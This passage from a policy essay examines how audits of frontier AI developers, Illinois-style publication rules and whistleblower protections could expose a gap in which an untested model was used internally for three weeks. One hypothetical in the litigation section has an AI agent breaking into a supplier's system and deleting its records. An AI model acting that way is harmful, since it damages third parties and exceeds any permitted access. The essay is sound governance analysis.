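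No document records the phone call, so the auditor can learn about the tester's objection only from someone who knows about it. Otherwise, the gap might look like a scheduling mistake. The difference matters because an Illinois auditor has to explain the rationale for a material deviation.

### Who would learn about the gap

This example assumes that the auditor finds out about the gap and considers it material. Its delayed rule gives officials the full report at once and gives the developer 12 months to fix the problem.

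| Rule | Board | State officials | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing published | 1 December 2028 | Only through a whistleblower, lawsuit or investigation | Only through a leak or lawsuit |
| Summary and redacted report, as in Illinois | 1 December 2028 | By 31 December 2028, redacted | By 31 December 2028, redacted |
| Publication only if unfixed | 1 December 2028 | 1 December 2028, in full | After 1 December 2029, or never |
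| Full report published | 1 December 2028 | By 31 December 2028, in full | By 31 December 2028, in full |

If the report stays private, the company risks little by telling the auditor about the gap. It will have to fix its procedures, and a court might order it to hand over the report, but customers and the Attorney General probably won't find out. The testers still risk angering the head of engineering, who may well read the report. The White House accord seems to allow this arrangement. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the accord as a set of voluntary commitments.

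Under the Illinois rule, the company would have to announce on its own website that it broke its framework. Breaking the framework is also an offence, with a fine of up to $1 million. Going by the small model earlier, the company has most reason to stay silent if the auditor is unlikely to find the gap without help. The rule changes less for the testers, who needn't be named, though their manager would have more reason to be angry.

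Silence also creates a legal risk that wouldn't exist under the private rule. If the auditor misses the gap and concludes that the developer substantially complied, the developer must publish a summary that repeats this conclusion. Executives who know about the gap may then be breaking the Act's separate ban on misleading statements about compliance with the framework. They could argue that the summary accurately reports what the auditor found, and it isn't clear who would win. The ban would be much harder to apply if the executives didn't know, because it has an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The ban therefore gives executives a reason to disclose the gap but gives the testers little reason to do so.

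Delayed publication gives the company a better reason to be open. Nobody can undo what happened in April, so "fixed" would have to mean that it can't easily happen again, for example because software blocks access to a model until the testers have recorded their results. The tester's account of the phone call would help the company design a fix good enough to keep the finding private. But the officials who judge the fix would have the full report, so the company might still fear a fine. Illinois would also have to change its law to use this rule, because its officials currently see only the redacted copy.

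Publishing the full report instead of a redacted one would add little in this case. The Illinois developer can't redact the gap merely because it is embarrassing, so the public should learn about it under either rule. Full publication would also reveal how the company tests for dangerous capabilities and perhaps who was on the phone call. The developer would then have a legitimate reason to show the auditor less, and the testers would be much more likely to be identified. For this finding, full publication would probably reduce candour by more than the extra information is worth.

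### Access, refusal and misleading answers

An Illinois auditor has a right to the usage log in the example, because it is reasonably necessary for checking whether the tests came first. But the Act doesn't list refusing to provide it as an offence. The Act does fine companies $1,000 a day for failing to file a statement of their owners and contact details. Legislators could add a similar fine for refusing an auditor, but it would need to be much larger, since a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $1,000 about every minute. The EU's Digital Services Act is a better model, because its maximum fine rises with a company's turnover.

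If the auditor asks whether the tests finished before wide internal use began, and the company says yes, it has probably broken the ban on false statements. But if the auditor asks only whether the tests took place, the company can say yes without lying. That answer might still be misleading, but the Attorney General would have trouble proving it. Precise questions therefore matter a great deal, because without them the auditor has to rely on staff to volunteer the information. Publication can help, because once one auditor has published a finding about early internal use, other auditors will know to ask about it.

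A law could go further and punish anyone who knows about a lapse and doesn't tell the auditor. Denmark did something similar when it fined people for failing to report aviation incidents, though it also protected those who reported. Without that protection, a tester who stayed silent in September would have a strong reason never to admit having known. Companies might also overwhelm the auditor with trivial disclosures. It seems more practical to punish refusal and false answers, and to rely on interviews and whistleblower protection for the rest.

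### Saying publicly that the company refused

If the developer won't hand over the usage log, the auditor could write that it asked for the log, was refused, and so can't confirm that the tests came first. Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to list anything excluded from the audit and explain why, including when the developer denied access. They also propose that auditors draw adverse inferences when a developer refuses without a good reason, as financial audit standards allow, and that an independent process settle disagreements.

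The Illinois Act requires the report to describe the information the auditor reviewed. It doesn't explicitly require a list of what the auditor requested but didn't get, though that list would be more useful. The auditor should also give the reason for each omission, so that readers can tell whether information is missing because of a refusal or because of caution, which is why so much was left out of the first EU platform audits.

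This measure works much better with publication. If only the board reads that management refused access, it may agree with management. Customers who read the same statement could think the refusal looks worse than the three-week gap. A developer might try to redact the statement on security grounds, but it would be hard to argue that acknowledging that a usage log exists puts anyone in danger.

The auditor can't report a refusal if it never thought to ask, so a public statement does nothing about the phone call.

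### Talking to staff alone

Interviews are the most direct way to learn about the phone call. Brundage and colleagues say that auditors may need them to verify information or to explore subjects that the company hasn't documented well. The Illinois Act doesn't mention interviews, so an auditor should probably secure a contractual right to hold them, to choose whom to interview, and to exclude managers and company lawyers. Lawyers insisted on joining every email thread after a data breach, so they would presumably want to attend these interviews too.

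Private interviews protect staff only if the published finding doesn't give them away. Suppose a tester tells the auditor about the gap, and the finding then describes the phone call. The head of engineering will know who talked. The auditor could instead use the conversation as a tip, request the usage log, and base the finding on the dates in it. If the auditor routinely asks every developer for that log, the head of engineering can't tell whether anyone talked.

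The public would learn less this way, because the finding would omit the tester's objection. The auditor could discuss the objection with the board's safety committee instead, but even that might expose the tester. I would usually accept the loss, since otherwise testers may tell the next auditor nothing.

### Whistleblower protection in Illinois

A tester who doesn't trust the auditor could go to the state. Under the law that the Illinois General Assembly passed, a developer may not use a contract to prevent a "covered employee" from making certain disclosures, or retaliate against one who makes them. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The four testers probably qualify, but an engineer who only used the model might not.

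The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The tests in the example turned out well, so a tester would have trouble showing danger. But a large developer must comply with its own framework, so the tester could report the gap as a violation.

According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the Illinois Act's whistleblower rules take effect in January 2027, but its framework and audit duties don't begin until January 2028. So during 2027, when companies may be going through private audits under the accord, breaking a framework won't in itself violate the Act.

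The law protects an employee's disclosures to the Attorney General, the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, federal authorities, people with authority over the employee, and other covered employees with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The auditor isn't on the list, which is strange because the law depends on auditors.

The Act partly makes up for this gap by amending Illinois's older Whistleblower Act. A new clause bars employers from retaliating against any employee who in good faith discloses a violation of the AI law to anyone. It would plausibly protect a tester who tells the auditor, and an engineer who isn't a covered employee. An existing clause also protects disclosures to a supervisor at a firm that has a contract with the employer, which could include an audit firm. But it seems to apply only if that supervisor tells the employer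 about the disclosure, which a nervous employee would want to avoid. Legislators could remove the doubt by adding auditors to the AI law's list.

Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it, and share the disclosures with officers and directors every quarter. If an employee accuses an officer or director, the company doesn't have to share the disclosure with that person. An auditor could ask to see these disclosures as evidence of whether the company followed its framework. A tester could therefore inform the auditor without meeting them, although it is hard to stay anonymous when only four testers know about the finding.

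Enforcement of the protections is weaker. Only the Attorney General can seek penalties under the AI law, and retaliation isn't among the offences that carry them. The law also doesn't give employees a right to sue over violations. By contrast, California lets covered employees sue over retaliation, seek a court order and recover their lawyers' fees, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026). New York's law has no whistleblower provisions, Davis Wright Tremaine writes. A tester who lost their job in Illinois might have to rely on the older Whistleblower Act, so its remedies could matter more than anything in the AI law.

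The Act also appears to contain a drafting mistake. It exempts employees' reports from freedom of information requests if made under Section 30, but the whistleblower rules are in Section 20. A court might well read the exemption as legislators presumably intended, but a frightened employee shouldn't have to depend on a court doing so.

Federal law may eventually offer more protection. Tech Policy Press' *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right on Its First Try* supports Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would protect employees who warn of a serious, specific threat to the public or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. That protection would help most where a framework is so vague that a dangerous decision doesn't violate it.

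Whistleblower protection can also make the company more candid, because it has less reason to hide the gap from the auditor if it expects the gap to become known anyway. Suppose each of the four testers has a 10 percent chance of reporting the gap to the state. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 34 percent. If better protection raises each tester's chance to 20 percent, the chance of at least one report rises to 59 percent. These numbers are only illustrative, since real colleagues would influence each other.

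### Keeping findings out of lawsuits

Suppose during the three weeks, an AI agent running on the new model breaks into a supplier's system and deletes its records. The supplier sues, arguing that the developer was careless to use an untested model. Under a use restriction, the supplier could read the published finding but couldn't use it as evidence. It would have to prove the gap another way, such as by obtaining the usage log and questioning the testers under oath.

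The obvious objection is that this shields negligence. An independent expert has already established that the developer broke its own safety rule, and the court would have to ignore that finding. The supplier might be able to afford to prove the breach again, but an injured individual might not. A developer could also tell the auditor its worst secrets to make them harder to use in court.

A narrow restriction would avoid much of this. It could cover the auditor's interview notes and conclusions but not the underlying facts or any document that existed before the audit, and it could lapse if the company lied to the auditor. The law on patient safety reports makes a similar distinction, since hospitals still have to hand over medical records. But a narrow restriction gives the company less reason to be candid, because the supplier's lawyers could still learn from the public finding exactly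 which log to request.

The evidence from hospitals is inconclusive, but it gives little reason to expect broad protection to increase candour much. Protecting interview notes seems worthwhile, because it might reassure the testers and takes little from the supplier, who can question the testers directly. Barring the published report from court is harder to justify. An Illinois rule might also not bind courts in other states, so developers could remain cautious.

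Few people, if any, have proposed such a restriction specifically for AI audits. Brundage and colleagues recommend a legal "safe harbor" for auditors and safety researchers who work in good faith and follow good practice. This would protect the auditor if, for example, the developer sued over a critical finding that hurt its share price, but it wouldn't stop the supplier from using the finding against the developer. They also warn against a liability gap in which neither the developer nor the auditor is responsible for harm. The Illinois Act doesn't restrict the use of audit findings in court.

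A restriction could apply to fines instead of lawsuits. The Illinois Act bases fines on the severity of the violation and doesn't mention whether the company volunteered it. Officials could promise lower fines for lapses that companies volunteer, which would reward candour without taking anything from victims. A discount would be easier to defend than full immunity, since the head of engineering knew the tests were unfinished.

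### When a year is too long

Developers may release several new models before a delayed finding becomes public. Gomez and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that major releases come about every 110 days. At that rate, there would be at least five releases between April 2028, the date of the gap, and December 2029, when the public would first read about it. Publication could come later if officials took time to judge the fix. By then, few people may still be using the model in question.

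The Illinois rule only partly solves this. Publication on 31 December 2028 would come almost nine months, or about two releases, after the gap began. Most of that delay comes from auditing once a year. Brundage and colleagues suggest additional reviews after major events, such as a new release or a serious incident. If wide internal use also triggered a review, an auditor might have found the gap in April.

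A finding about how a company makes decisions may stay useful longer than one about a particular model. Gomez and colleagues expect assurance about a model's behaviour to go out of date quickly, but assurance about governance to last, because companies rarely change who has authority over what. The gap in the example is mainly a governance problem. If the head of engineering could ignore the tests in April 2028, customers in December 2029 would still want to know whether that had changed.

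If a rule delays publication of AI audit findings, the delay should be much shorter than 12 months. One option is to publish a finding after 90 days or when the developer starts using its next major model, whichever comes first, unless the developer has fixed the problem. In 90 days, a company can write software to block access. Some problems will take longer to fix, and the rule could allow an extension for those if the company publicly announces that it has an unresolved finding.

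### What redactions can hide

The Illinois developer can't delete the whole finding, but it could redact the dates and the number of engineers by arguing that they are trade secrets because they show rivals how quickly it develops models. Readers would then learn that the tests were late, but not whether by three days or three months.

A developer that stretches the grounds for redaction takes some risk. Failing to publish a "compliant document" is an offence listed in the Act, and a report with improper redactions arguably isn't compliant. But the Attorney General would have to suspect that a redaction was improper without being able to read the text under it. Brundage and colleagues propose sending disputes about redaction to arbitration, or to a standard-setting body once one exists. This would work only if someone who has read the full report can start a dispute, and the auditor is the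 best candidate.

Auditors can also make their findings harder to hide. An auditor who expects the developer to remove the dates could write that the engineers used the model for most of the planned testing period. Readers would then know that the gap was serious without learning much about the company's schedule.

### Who pays the auditor

If the report stays private, the public has to trust an auditor whom the developer chose and pays. The auditor might decide that a three-week gap with reassuring test results isn't serious, and no outsider could challenge that decision. Desai adds that the accord doesn't explain how to handle conflicts of interest, so it leaves open whether a company could hire a firm that helped design the controls under review. Customers who never saw a report would be unlikely to notice such a conflict.

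This problem remains when findings are published, but people can check the signed document later. If the gap comes to light in 2030, they can see which auditor failed to mention it.

The Illinois ban on fees that depend on the audit's result helps, but Brundage and colleagues point out that an auditor may still worry about losing the next contract. In other fields, auditors are often considered too dependent on a client that provides more than 10 or 15 percent of their fees. A specialist firm that earned its income equally from six frontier developers would get about 17 percent from each, so it would exceed both limits even if it audited the whole industry.

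They discuss several alternatives, including payment by insurers, a regulator-run pool, and an industry levy. They don't recommend one, because there is little evidence about how well these arrangements work, but they want to see progress by the end of 2026. Both Illinois and the accord still have developers hire their own auditors.

Developers might also tell a more independent auditor less. Brundage and colleagues think insurers deserve particular attention because they have a financial interest in measuring risk accurately. But companies that had suffered data breaches often withheld information from their insurers, even after the insurers had paid their claims. Developers might be wary of an auditor paid by a regulator, as pilots were of reporting to the FAA. Paying auditors from an industry levy might work better, provided that the independent body collecting it can't fine developers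 or raise their premiums.
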